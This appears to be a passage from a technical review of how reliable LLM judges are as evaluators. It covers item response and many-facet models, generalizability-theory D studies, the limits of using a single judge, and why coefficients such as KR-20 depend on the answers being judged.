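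No judge passed on every criterion. GPT-4o passed on 6 of the 20, and Qwen3-30B on none. The results also depended heavily on the task. On SummEval, 9 of the 28 combinations of judge and criterion passed, but none of the 42 on images did, because C_V ranged from 0.16 to 1.32. For all 42, ρ was at least 0.80.

Choi and colleagues conclude that larger models are less sensitive to wording on text tasks. Their results for the two Qwen3 models mostly support this on summaries, but on HelpSteer-2, a collection of chatbot answers, the larger model had the higher C_V on three of the five criteria, including 0.78 against 0.21 for coherence. More detailed instructions often lowered C_V. GPT-4o's C_V for the naturalness of chat replies fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with detailed definitions of the criteria, and to 0.01 when the judge also reasoned before scoring. But the same two changes raised Llama 4 Scout's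 C_V for coherence from 0.33 to 0.53.

C_V is a questionable measure of consistency because it doesn't compare the scores themselves. If one version of the prompt makes the judge score every answer exactly one point lower, the groups contain the same answers as before and the variances within them don't change, so C_V is zero. The fitted thresholds would still show the shift.

A single score can also change the result. Suppose the judge uses four score levels under every version, and θ has the same variance within each level. C_V is then zero. If the judge scores one answer at a fifth level under one version, that group of one has zero variance, which lowers the average variance for that version by a quarter under the paper's formula. C_V rises to at least 0.115, and the judge fails.

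The cut-off for ρ also needs care, because ρ describes the estimate from all four prompt versions together, and most evaluators use a single prompt. If the versions are equally informative, a ρ of 0.7 for four corresponds to about 0.37 for one, by the standard formula for the effect of test length.

The scale also limits ρ. The lowest values in the study, 0.34 to 0.53, were for a yes/no question about whether chat replies were understandable. On a yes/no scale, a judge that gives the same verdict under all four versions can only divide the answers into two groups. With normally distributed quality, equal groups and a sharp threshold between them, ρ is about 0.64, so even a perfectly consistent judge would fail. Unequal groups lower ρ further, because it depends on the answers as well as the judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues that a related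 coefficient also depends on both. Finer scales gave higher values. When GPT-4o scored naturalness on five levels instead of three, ρ rose from 0.57 to 0.95.

The second phase, meant for judges that pass the first, does need human scores. It fits the same model to those scores and compares the resulting range and distribution of θ with those obtained from the judge's scores.

### A model of items, judges and conditions

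Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, apply a similar model to pairwise choices by a panel of judges. Their aim is to predict which of the panel's majority verdicts are wrong. They don't rerun the judges. Instead they read the probability p that the judge's model assigns to the verdict "A", and model its log-odds for item i, judge j and condition c:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a_j q_i + b_j + δ_c + κ_jc + error.

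The item term, q_i, is the panel's shared preference for answer A over answer B. Ba and colleagues stress that it measures consensus, not correctness. Each judge has a discrimination, a_j, which measures how strongly it responds to that consensus, and a general tendency to choose A, b_j. A condition is a change such as reversing the answers or using a stricter rubric. Its effect has a part common to all judges, δ_c, and a part specific to each judge, κ_jc. Both are zero in the original condition.

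The judge from the first section picks A with probability 0.9 when A comes first and 0.6 when A comes second. These probabilities have log-odds of 2.20 and 0.41, so the total effect of the swap, δ_c + κ_jc, is −1.79. The model assumes this effect is the same for all of the judge's items.

Ba and colleagues use the fitted model to calculate three warning signs for each item. The first is how close the panel's predicted preference is to an even split. The second is high when a judge is unsure, or when its probability differs from what the other judges' responses predict. The third is how much a change of condition would alter the predicted probabilities. They convert each sign to a percentile among other unlabelled items and combine the percentiles into a risk score between 0 and 1.

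To test the score, they used gold labels to find the panel's errors on five benchmarks. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong verdict has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. A useless score would get 0.5. The baselines are four simpler measures of uncertainty, such as how evenly the votes are split.

| Benchmark | Items | Judges | Panel error rate | AUROC, risk score | AUROC, best baseline | Error rate in the safer half |
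|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (human preferences) | 17,325 | 17 | 34.3% | 0.696 | 0.674 | 19.5% |
| HaluEval (invented facts) | 20,000 | 6 | 19.4% | 0.732 | 0.728 | 7.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 28,084 | 17 | 23.0% | 0.794 | 0.787 | 6.2% |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 419 | 5 | 37.1% | 0.654 | 0.640 | 23.8% |
| LLMEval² (preferences) | 200 | 5 | 21.0% | 0.632 | 0.603 | 16.0% |

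The average AUROC was 0.702, compared with 0.673 for the best single baseline, the entropy of the judges' average probability. This is a moderate ability to find errors, and the baseline achieves most of it without the model. On HaluEval and MMLU, which had only the original condition and so lacked the third warning sign, the model added less than 0.01. On LLMBar and LLMEval², the gains were smaller than the variation between repeated random splits of the data.

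The model helped more on items where the votes did not indicate an error. Ba and colleagues compared right and wrong verdicts that had identical votes from the same judges. Vote counts cannot distinguish these verdicts, but the risk score had an AUROC of 0.693, against 0.621 for the best baseline. Accepting only the half of the items with the lowest risk also cut the average error rate from about 27% to 15%. In most of the remaining errors, the judges presumably agree confidently on the wrong verdict, and Ba and colleagues warn that a low score does not guarantee a correct one.

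Their third sign, "perturbation sensitivity", measures an item's sensitivity only indirectly. The model has no term for how a condition affects a particular item, so the program applies the average effects of each condition to the item's estimated preference. An item whose verdicts reverse after a swap can get a high value, because its q_i is estimated from all conditions and ends up near zero. But so can an item on which the judges are mildly undecided in every condition.

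### What the fitted model leaves unexplained

Cong and colleagues examined residuals, the differences between the scores a fitted model predicts and the actual ones. They had 17 open-weight judges, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, score the 1,600 SummEval summaries on four criteria. They fitted one many-facet model to the judges' scores and another to the scores of eight people.

The root-mean-square residual was 0.83 points for the judges and 0.89 for the people, on a scale from 1 to 5. Cong and colleagues define the "residual hardness" of a summary on one criterion as its average absolute residual. The rank correlation between the two models' estimates was 0.371 for quality but only 0.089 for hardness. With only the three human experts and the seven largest judges, the correlation rose to 0.688 for quality but was still only 0.092 for hardness. Judges and people can thus largely agree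 on which summaries are good, even though the summaries where their ratings deviate most from their own models differ.

Each judge scored each summary once on each criterion, with sampling turned off. A rerun would mostly have reproduced the same scores and the same residuals, so these residuals are mostly not random noise.

Some of the residuals probably come from the model's assumption that a summary has a single quality. A fluent summary that gets a fact wrong should score high for fluency and low for factual consistency, but the model has one θ for both, so even perfect scores would leave residuals. Cong and colleagues classed 74.7% of the factual-consistency scores as hard for the judges and 50.8% as hard for people, and suggest that checking facts is difficult for language models. But a single θ that fits factual consistency badly could also produce this pattern.

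Their own check gives this explanation some support. Among people, large residuals usually went with disagreement between raters. Hardness correlated at −0.83 to −0.87 with a measure of agreement that gives credit for near misses, compared with only −0.37 to −0.62 among the judges. The judges' residuals were therefore often large where the judges agreed fairly well with one another but not with the model. Adding a term for each judge's severity on each criterion changed little, but a model with that term still cannot represent a summary that is good on one criterion and bad on another.

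### Relative and absolute severity

The graded response model uses θ and b_k only through their difference, θ − b_k. Adding 1 to every answer's θ and to every judge's thresholds therefore leaves every predicted probability unchanged. As a result, the scores can show that one judge is more severe than another, but not whether a panel of lenient judges scored mediocre answers or a panel of strict judges scored good ones.

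Even that requires some overlap in the answers the judges score. If two judges score entirely different answers, the shift can apply to one judge and its answers alone, so the data cannot determine which judge is stricter.

The unit of measurement is also arbitrary, because doubling every θ and every threshold while halving every a leaves the model's predictions unchanged. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) similarly proves that, for pairwise choices, the data determine the scores only up to a common shift and the discriminations only up to a common factor. It adds that discrimination is relative to the ranking the model has learned and does not measure correctness.

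Programs settle these questions by convention. Cong and colleagues centre the parameters on zero, while Ahn and Choi and colleagues assume that θ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. *LLM Judges as Raters* uses the human scores to fix the zero point. Using the judges' average instead did not change the order of the 12 judges or the 219-point gap between the extremes, so only the finding that Claude Sonnet 4.6 is 189 points too strict depends on the human scores.

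Choi and colleagues appear to overlook this in their second phase. They suggest that a large distance between the judge's and the people's distributions of θ can reveal a systematically lenient or strict judge. But each distribution comes from a separate fit that assumes a mean of 0. If a judge gave every answer one point more than people did, its thresholds would be lower but its θ values would be the same as the people's, so the distance would be zero.

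A bias can go undetected in the same way when it always accompanies a real difference. *OSCAR* (2026) gives an example with two answers and two judges from two model families. In one scenario, the answers are equally good and the judges are unbiased. In the other, the first answer is better by one unit, but the judge from its own family undervalues it by one unit and the other judge overvalues its own family's answer by the same amount. In both scenarios, the first answer's expected win rate is 50% with either judge and in either order, so no number of reruns or swaps can distinguish the scenarios. A judge from a third family could distinguish them if it has no bias towards either of the other two families.

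### Priors, unused scores and correlated runs

When the data do not determine a parameter, its estimate depends on the prior, which is an assumption, made before seeing the data, about which values are plausible. If a judge's scores rise with θ in perfect steps, the best-fitting a is infinite, so Ahn adds a penalty to keep it finite. Choi and colleagues use a prior that puts 95% of the probability for a between about 0.4 and 2.7. Ba and colleagues pull each q_i towards zero. With a_j = 1 and no other effects, this shrinks the average log-odds of an item with five responses by a sixth, but barely changes that of an item with thirty.

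These choices mainly affect small data sets, but a prior can also determine what counts as quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) examines a correction for judges that favour elaborate answers. The correction assumes that true quality is unrelated to elaboration, so it attributes any part of apparent quality that correlates with elaboration to bias. In simulations, it became harmful when the true correlation between quality and elaboration exceeded about 0.45. It helped on LLMBar's adversarial pairs but made results worse on SummEval.

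If a judge with a 5-point scale gives only 3s, 4s and 5s, its scores contain almost no information about its two lowest thresholds. Choi and colleagues leave these thresholds out and advise against comparing a and b_k between judges that use different parts of the scale. They compare θ instead. A many-facet model with common steps gives the judge the panel's thresholds, so the judge's avoidance of low scores will appear partly as leniency and partly as residuals.

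The most doubtful assumption is that verdicts are independent of one another once θ is known. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that language-model judges share training data and model families, so their errors may well be correlated. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) likewise calls independence the fragile part of its own model. Ahn's method still beat the plain average in about 96% of panels containing two models from one family, but the average is also vulnerable to correlated errors, so this isn't strong evidence that the assumption is harmless.

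Reruns of the same judge violate this assumption most clearly. Suppose a judge's score for an answer is the sum of three independent parts: the answer's quality, with variance 1, the judge's stable but mistaken opinion of that answer, also with variance 1, and random noise, with variance 0.1. An evaluator runs the judge ten times and enters the runs as separate judges. The model attributes everything the runs have in common to quality, so it puts the reliability of their average at 2/2.01, or 0.995, but quality accounts for only about half of the variance in that average.

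The same objection applies to Choi and colleagues' four prompt versions, since one model answers all of them. Any quirk of that model that persists when the prompt's wording changes through typing errors and synonyms becomes part of θ, although Choi and colleagues describe θ as an intrinsic property of the answer. On the image tasks, ρ was between 0.80 and 0.96, yet the judges' scores had almost no correlation with people's. A statistical model can include a separate term for each judge's stable opinion of each answer, but only if several judges have scored the same answers.

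## Varying the conditions: generalizability theory and the limits of a single judge

A reliability coefficient depends on which differences between scores count as real. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, had seven language models, all now superseded, grade Chinese compositions by 30 students at US colleges. For stories, the average correlation between two models' scores on the same task was 0.54. When Song and colleagues allowed the task to vary as well, the coefficient fell to 0.39. For replies to an email, it fell from 0.65 to 0.29. Both calculations used the same scores, but some students did better on one task than on another, which the first calculation counts as a real difference between students and the second counts as error.

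In generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, the investigator must decide before calculating anything what the scores should tell apart (the object of measurement) and which conditions could acceptably replace one another. Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, stresses that these choices belong to the investigator and that someone else may reasonably choose differently.

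The method has two stages. A "G study" collects scores under every combination of the facets' conditions (a crossed design) and estimates a variance component for each facet and interaction. A "D study" uses these components to project the error of any planned design.

### A worked example

Suppose a model scores three answers from 1 to 10 under two wordings of the judging prompt, with two runs under each.

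| Answer | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9, 10 | 5, 6 | 7.5 |
| Y | 6, 5 | 6, 5 | 5.5 |
| Z | 4, 5 | 3, 2 | 3.5 |
| Mean | 6.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Reruns never differ by more than a point, but X scores far above Y under prompt 1 and level with it under prompt 2. An analysis of variance gives mean squares of 16 for answers, 12 for prompts, 4 for their interaction and 0.5 for runs. Random noise inflates all four, and the interaction also inflates those for answers and prompts. The variance components for answers and prompts are therefore their mean squares minus the interaction mean square, divided by the number of scores behind each mean (four per answer and six per prompt). The interaction component is its mean square minus the one for runs, divided by the two scores in each cell.

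| Component | Calculation | Variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | (16 − 4)/4 | 3.00 | Some answers score higher under all conditions |
| Prompts | (12 − 4)/6 | 1.33 | One wording is stricter |
| Answer × prompt | (4 − 0.5)/2 | 1.75 | The wordings favour different answers |
| Runs | 0.5 | 0.50 | Random noise |

Only the run component is random noise. The prompt component and the interaction are systematic, since the judge would score X low again on a rerun with prompt 2. If the evaluator also varied the judge model, the judge component would measure differences in severity, and the answer × judge interaction would measure each judge's stable biases for or against particular answers, which the item response models in the last section wrongly counted as quality.

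These twelve scores have at least three reliability coefficients. If only the run may change, the interaction counts as a real difference, and the coefficient is (3 + 1.75)/(3 + 1.75 + 0.5) = 0.90. If the wording may change too, it is 3/(3 + 1.75 + 0.5) = 0.57. Both apply to rankings, which a prompt's strictness doesn't affect as long as every answer gets the same prompt. If the level of the score matters, as it does with a pass mark, the prompt component also counts as error, and the coefficient falls to 3/6.58 = 0.46. Statisticians call the coefficient for rankings Eρ² and the one for levels Φ.

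For a D study, the evaluator divides each error component by the number of conditions that the new design averages over. With n_p prompts and n_r runs of each, the error variance for rankings is

1.75/n_p + 0.5/(n_p n_r).

Ten runs of one prompt raise the coefficient from 0.57 to 0.625, and infinitely many would raise it only to 0.632, because more runs don't reduce the interaction. Running two prompts once each gives 0.73.

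If the evaluator had made only one run per cell, the noise would have merged with the interaction. The first score in each cell gives a single figure of 2.17 for the two together, and nothing in the data shows how much of it would recur. Separating them takes at least two runs per cell. (It also takes far more data than this, since three answers and two prompts can't give useful estimates.)

The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) applies the method to a larger design with simulated scores. Three models score 120 language learners' requests to a professor, with four prompts and five runs. Krippendorff's α between runs of the same model and prompt was 0.91 to 0.94, which most researchers would accept. When prompts and models also varied, the reliability of a single score was 0.74. Five runs raised it to 0.78, but four calls spread over two prompts and two models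 raised it to 0.88. Kishore chose the variance components in advance, so these figures illustrate the method and are not evidence about real judges.

The simulation also included a bias shared by all three models: they gave longer requests higher scores, by 0.23 points per standard deviation of length beyond what human raters gave. This increased the component for real differences between the requests and made the scores look more reliable. The bias showed up only when Kishore compared the models' scores with the human ones.

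### Why more items cannot make up for a single judge

On a leaderboard, the object of measurement is the model that writes the answers. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, September 2026) calls this a "system", meaning a model with a particular prompt configuration. The study analyses 350,000 judgments. Nine judges scored the answers of 42 systems (14 models in three configurations each) from 0 to 5, with three runs each. The prompts came from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2 and a fourth set that Anand chose because systems' scores on it differed widely.

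When all systems face the same items and judges, item difficulty and judge severity cancel out, and the error variance of a system's average score is

σ_δ² = σ_si²/n_i + σ_sj²/n_j + σ_sij²/(n_i n_j) + σ_e²/(n_i n_j n_r),

where n_i, n_j and n_r are the numbers of items, judges and runs. The first term reflects systems doing better on some items than on others. The second reflects judges favouring different systems, the third reflects judges favouring different systems on particular items, and the last is random noise. The reliability coefficient is σ_s²/(σ_s² + σ_δ²), where σ_s² is the variance between systems.

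The second term contains no n_i. With one judge and more and more items, the other three terms shrink towards zero, but σ_sj² remains, so the coefficient approaches

σ_s²/(σ_s² + σ_sj²).

Adding items cannot raise reliability above this ceiling. Anand notes that the formula follows directly from standard theory, and that the study's contribution is to measure the ceiling for commonly used benchmarks.

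The formula also gives a threshold for the difference between two systems, 1.96√(2σ_δ²). A smaller difference could easily be due to the choice of items and judge. Anand calls this threshold the minimum detectable difference, but a true difference of exactly this size would pass the test only about half the time. On MT-Bench, with all nine judges in the analysis, the threshold for one judge and 30 items was 0.63 points. Anand's variance components imply that more than half of the error variance in this design comes from σ_sj². Doubling the items would lower the threshold to about 0.56. Adding a second judge instead, which requires the same number of judgments, would lower it to about 0.48. With one judge, even infinitely many items would lower it only to about 0.47.

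The ceiling depends heavily on which judges the evaluator considers acceptable. Six of the nine judges were current models. The other three, which Anand added to test the method, were a deliberately weak judge, an older one, and a copy of one of the six accessed through a different provider. The table gives the ceiling, its 95% interval, and the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 with 30 items and three runs.

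| Items | Ceiling, six current judges | Ceiling, all nine | Judges needed, six current | Judges needed, all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected set | 0.929 (0.89–0.95) | 0.746 (0.66–0.81) | 1 | 2 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.918 (0.86–0.95) | 0.792 (0.69–0.86) | 1 | 2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.829 (0.71–0.90) | 0.706 (0.55–0.80) | 3 | 7 |
| MT-Bench | 0.798 (0.68–0.87) | 0.600 (0.44–0.71) | 5 | 25 |

Anand treats the figures for the six judges as the main result, since nobody would use the other three. On this basis, one good judge is enough for two of the four sets, and the ceiling is a serious obstacle only on MT-Bench. The Arena-Hard figures come from only 17 items, compared with 30 to 42 for the other sets.

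With 120 calls per system on MT-Bench, error was lowest using 30 items and four judges. With 360 calls it was lowest using 60 items and six judges, and with 1,080 calls using 108 items and ten judges. A single run was best in all three cases. Averaging the judges' scores into one gives the same benefit. When Anand formed random groups of two or three judges and averaged their scores, σ_sj² fell by almost exactly the predicted factor, with a median ratio of observed to predicted variance of 1.01.

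Many published improvements are smaller than these thresholds. Anand found 17 papers that reported a gain on MT-Bench. The median gain was 0.17 points after conversion to the 0–5 scale, and all 17 were below 0.54, the threshold for one judge and MT-Bench's full 80 items. That threshold is based on all nine judges and Anand's own scoring instructions, so it is probably too high for a good judge with better instructions.

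### Scoring instructions and pairwise choices

MT-Bench has its own judging template, a scale from 1 to 10 and, for mathematics, reasoning and coding questions, reference answers by GPT-4. Anand used these instead of the general instructions, with the same systems and items and eight of the original judges. The ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798 (the same as the six-judge figure in the table, by coincidence), and the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3. The cost per call didn't change.

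The number of items a single judge needs also rises sharply as reliability approaches its ceiling. A reliability of 0.75 requires either two judges with 30 items or one judge with 77. A reliability of 0.78 requires either three judges with 30 items or one with 209. One judge cannot reach 0.80 with any number of items.

Anand changed the template, the scale and the reference answers together, so the results don't show which change helped. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) provides some evidence that it was the reference answers. Two models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, graded answers to 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams. With full grading instructions, differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the score variance, the choice of judge for 0.2%, and the interaction between answer and judge for 4.3%. On 12 of the questions, removing the detailed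 criteria but keeping the official answer left the reliability of a single judge at about 0.88. Removing the official answer as well lowered it to 0.63.

Lin concludes that one judge is enough, partly because the coefficient stayed at 0.92 whether the panel had two judges or six. But that coefficient, ICC(2,1), estimates the reliability of a single judge whatever the panel's size, so it wouldn't have risen even if averaging helped. The better argument for using one judge is that 0.92 is already high. The 95.6% isn't comparable with Anand's figures because it includes differences between questions, which don't help to rank the models. And a judge given an official answer nearly has a gold label, which open-ended writing tasks lack.

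Human raters can also agree very closely if the task allows it. *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2000) describes a California science assessment with three raters and five practical tasks. The variance components involving raters were close to zero, apart from the residual, while the student × task component was 0.493, compared with 0.298 for students. One rater was enough, but a reliability of 0.80 required nine tasks. Brennan attributes the close agreement to clear scoring rules and well-trained raters.

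Pairwise choices raised the ceiling even more than MT-Bench's own protocol did. In a smaller experiment, four judges compared answers from 12 systems with GPT-4o-mini's answers to the same 24 prompts, twice in each order. After Anand averaged over the two orders, the ceiling for one judge was 0.986, with a 95% interval of 0.934 to 1.000. The estimate uses only the 11 systems with complete data, which are easy to tell apart because their win rates ranged from 10% to 87%. Without the models from 2023, the ceiling was 0.954 in one order and 0.974 in the other, with an interval as low as 0.824 in the less favourable case. Even that is above the highest ceiling for scoring with all nine judges, though not above the best ones for the six current judges.

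Even when the ceiling is high, one judge may be unable to detect small differences. The threshold for one judge was 19.1 percentage points of win rate with 30 items and 10.1 points with 500. Of 53 published gains in win rate, with a median of 7 points, 37 fell below the threshold for their benchmark's usual size. Anand attributes this to the limited number of items, not the ceiling. But the study's own estimate of σ_sj², 0.0011, implies a threshold of 9.2 points with unlimited items, so judges' disagreement about systems is the main obstacle here too. That estimate is uncertain, and those from the two separate orders are smaller and would put the limit at about 5 to 8 points. With 500 items, a second judge would lower the threshold from 10.1 to 7.5 points.

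The order of the answers also affects pairwise choices. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, which is more than the median published gain. This advantage varied between systems with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and reached 25 points for one of them. Always using the same order would cancel the advantage out of a leaderboard only if it were the same for every system, so evaluators need to run both orders.

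### How judge choice compares with reruns

Anand's first attempt to measure run variance failed. The service that passed requests to the judges cached their replies, so 99.8% of the repeats were copies of the first reply and the measured run variance was zero. Anand discovered the fault because the program had logged an identifier for each reply, and the copies had the same identifier as the original.

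Other studies also found that changing the judge usually changes the scores more than rerunning it does. In *MÖVE*, the benchmark for the German public sector, one judge's scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054 over ten runs, depending on the metric. Across three judges, the standard deviation was 0.100 to 0.221. Random noise would explain only about 6% to 18% of the variance between the judges, so most of it must be systematic.

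Messing (April 2026) reports a similar result in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Three judges classified 141 answers to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, as safe or unsafe across several prompt wordings, temperatures and runs. The table shows how much each source contributed to the variance of the overall average.

| Source | Share of variance |
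|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Items within a category | 20.8% |
| Item × judge | 16.7% |
| Prompt × judge | 12.4% |
| Runs | under 0.5% |

These shares exaggerate the contrast between judges and runs. Messing notes that run noise was large for individual items, but it nearly vanishes in an average over 141 items, several prompts and many runs, whereas the judge component is divided only by three. The largest share, 43.8%, is also a difference in severity, which matters for a claim such as "94% of answers are safe" but would cancel when the same judge compares systems.

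According to the D study, using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many judge calls. Using five prompts, three judges and eight runs would cut it by only another 5% and require 120 times as many calls as one judge with one prompt.

Ignoring the judge and prompt components also makes confidence intervals misleading. Messing calculated intervals for Chatbot Arena matches in the usual way, using one judge and one prompt and accounting only for which matches were sampled. The intervals did reasonably well with 100 matches, but with 2,000 they contained the average over all 15 combinations of judge and prompt only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed them around the result for one judge and prompt.

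The choice of judge can also change which model ranks first. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer MT-Bench's questions and score all the answers, including their own. The top model differed from the five-judge panel's choice in 51% of resamples when one randomly chosen judge scored everything, and in 20% when the five judges took turns, with the same total number of calls. The top three models averaged 8.75, 8.72 and 8.61 across the judges, so many of these changes involved very small differences.

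Most of these designs have no facet for the different answers a system might write to the same question, though these can matter more than rerunning the judge. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) separates the two effects by collecting three answers to each question and judging each answer three times. In its results, new answers changed a system's score 1.6 to 3.1 times as much as new runs of the judges did. Anand's formula has no term for variation between answers, so that variation becomes part of σ_si² and the other interactions.

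### Few judges, chosen by hand

Estimating a variance component precisely requires many conditions, and most studies have only a few judges. In Kishore's simulation, the estimated variance in severity among the three models was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Anand's intervals for the ceiling are narrower, but they don't account for uncertainty from the choice of judges. The nine-judge interval for MT-Bench has an upper limit of 0.71, but leaving out three judges moved the estimate to 0.798.

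The formulas also treat judges as random draws from a larger population, but evaluators choose them by hand. Anand's six current judges, for example, are three models of different sizes from each of two companies. Evaluators can instead treat the judges as fixed and claim only to measure how this panel scores. Disagreements among the judges then count as part of what is measured. In Kishore's example, with four prompts and three models, this raises the coefficient from 0.93 to 0.98.

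Zhu and colleagues take this view of their five judges. If K of the K_tot judges on the panel score everything, and σ_γ² is the variance between the panel's judges, the error from the choice of judges is

(σ_γ²/K) × (K_tot − K)/(K_tot − 1),

which is zero when all of them take part. They point out that any bias common to the whole panel remains in its average.

Such shared errors seem to be large. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each labeled by 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, was 0.39. A panel of k judges carries as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent ones, which is 2.2 for these nine and would stay below 2.6 however many judges were added at the same φ. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its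 best member 71.8%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* uses the same formula and finds that ten open-weight judges are equivalent to 3.5 independent ones on RewardBench.

Both calculations require gold labels. A D study alone can project how quickly a panel's average stabilizes, but not how close it will be to the truth. In Anand's results on SummEval, for example, going from ten articles and one judge to 50 articles and nine judges raised the reliability coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96, but Kendall's τ with the experts' ranking of the systems rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

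Finally, σ_s² depends on which systems the evaluator compares. Anand's 42 systems ranged from 2024 models to current ones. With only ten current frontier models, the share of variance due to systems fell from 4.5% to 2.8% on MT-Bench, though it was still 15.7% on Arena-Hard. What counts as a system also matters, because more than half of the variance between systems on MT-Bench came from different configurations of the same model. If the evaluator compares the 14 models instead of the 42 configurations, the same scores give MT-Bench a ceiling of 0.40 with nine judges, down from 0.60.

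## The objection that reliability figures describe the answers, not the judge

Anand's results for current frontier models illustrate that a reliability coefficient can change when only the answers change. Zhu's *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (September 2026) generalizes this into the objection that some of the coefficients evaluators report for judges give almost no information about the judge.

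The argument is about the simplest design, in which one judge goes through a set of answers once, under one prompt. With a checklist, this produces a table with a row for each answer and a column for each yes/no question. An evaluator can work out from the table how much the answers differ and how much the questions differ, but measuring the judge's contribution would require a comparison, such as a second judge or a second wording of the prompt. Because one judge under one prompt supplies no variance of its own, Zhu argues that no coefficient computed from the table can be attributed to the judge.

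### KR-20 and Cronbach's alpha

The usual coefficient for such a table is KR-20, which Kuder and Richardson published in 1937. If the checklist has K questions, p_j is the share of answers that get a "yes" on question j, and s² is the variance of the answers' total scores, then

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ p_j(1 − p_j)/s²).

If the questions are unrelated, s² equals the sum of the questions' separate variances and KR-20 is 0. If answers that satisfy one question also tend to satisfy the others, the totals spread out more and KR-20 rises. Cronbach's alpha, from 1951, is the general form. It replaces p_j(1 − p_j) with the variance of the scores on question j, so it also works for graded scores. (It has nothing to do with Krippendorff's α.)

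KR-20 does not depend on whether the verdicts are right. Suppose a judge ignores a ten-question checklist and tosses one coin per answer, saying "yes" to everything or "no" to everything. Each question has a variance of 0.25, so the sum is 2.5. Each total is either 0 or 10, so the totals have a variance of 25, and KR-20 is (10/9) × (1 − 0.1) = 1. But a perfect judge gets a KR-20 of about 0 if the answers satisfy each question independently and at the same rate.

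### A judge compared with error-free verdicts

Zhu tested this on answers whose correct verdicts were known in advance. A program wrote 14 short answers to each of 15 questions, such as how a refrigerator moves heat out of its interior. Each question had a checklist of ten facts, and each answer included a random selection of them, often with a plausible false or irrelevant statement in place of a missing fact. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged each of the 210 answers once, at temperature 1. Thirty replies did not contain ten readable verdicts, which left 180 answers to 13 questions.

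The judge got 85 of the 1,800 verdicts wrong, or 4.72%. KR-20 was 0.5223 on its verdicts and would have been 0.5231 if the judge had made no mistakes. The judge's errors therefore don't explain the mediocre reliability, although an evaluator who saw only the 0.5223 might blame them.

The match is close partly by luck. If the judge had made errors at the same rate on each checklist line but independently, KR-20 would have averaged 0.482. The real errors tended to cluster in the same answers, which pushed the coefficient back up. They were also nearly all lenient, which KR-20 does not measure. The judge accepted 10.4% of the missing facts and rejected only 0.1% of those present.

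The simulations are stronger evidence because they vary the answers and the error rate separately. Each simulated answer had its own chance of including any given fact, and the judge reversed each verdict with a fixed probability. The table gives the average KR-20.

| Answers' chances of including a fact | No errors | 4.72% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every answer | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
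| 40% to 60% | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 30% to 70% | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 20% to 80% | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 10% to 90% | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

The same judge, with 4.72% errors, can get a reliability score anywhere from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on the answers it judges. A judge with 10% errors on moderately varied answers gets about the same score as one with 20% errors on very varied answers.

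KR-20 depends on the covariance between checklist questions. Random errors at rate e multiply this covariance by (1 − 2e)², or 0.82 when e is 4.72%. Widening the answers' range from 40–60% to 10–90% multiplies the covariance by 16.

### Range restriction

The same problem affects every coefficient of the form

reliability = true variance/(true variance + error variance).

Suppose a judge's scores have an error variance of 1, so they are typically off by about a point. If the true scores of the answers have a variance of 4, reliability is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.80. If another set of answers is more uniform, with a true variance of 1, reliability is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50, even though the judge is equally precise. Psychologists call this effect range restriction.

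A good measurement can look unreliable when the things it measures differ little. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a printed colour word, and they are consistently slower when the word and the ink don't match. *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science* explains that such tasks became popular partly because the size of the effect varies little between people, which makes it easy to replicate. That small variation also makes the task poor at telling people apart. Similarly, a judge can look unreliable on a benchmark of uniformly strong answers, because the answers differ little in quality.

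*What we talk about when we talk about reliability*, a comment on a study of brain scans, warns that a very varied group of people can also produce a high reliability coefficient even when the method is poor.

The rerun α from the section on chance correction also depends on the answers, but unlike KR-20 from a single pass, it contains some information about the judge because it compares several runs.

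### Two statistics for pass marks

Evaluators often need only a pass-or-fail decision, for example when choosing which answers to keep as training data. Zhu examines two statistics that can be mistaken for the probability that such a decision is correct.

Φ(λ) adapts the last section's Φ to a pass mark λ. It is the average squared distance of the true scores from the pass mark, divided by the same quantity for the observed scores. If every answer's true score is 2 points from the pass mark and the error variance is 1, Φ(λ) is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.80, but with normally distributed errors about 98% of the pass/fail decisions would be right.

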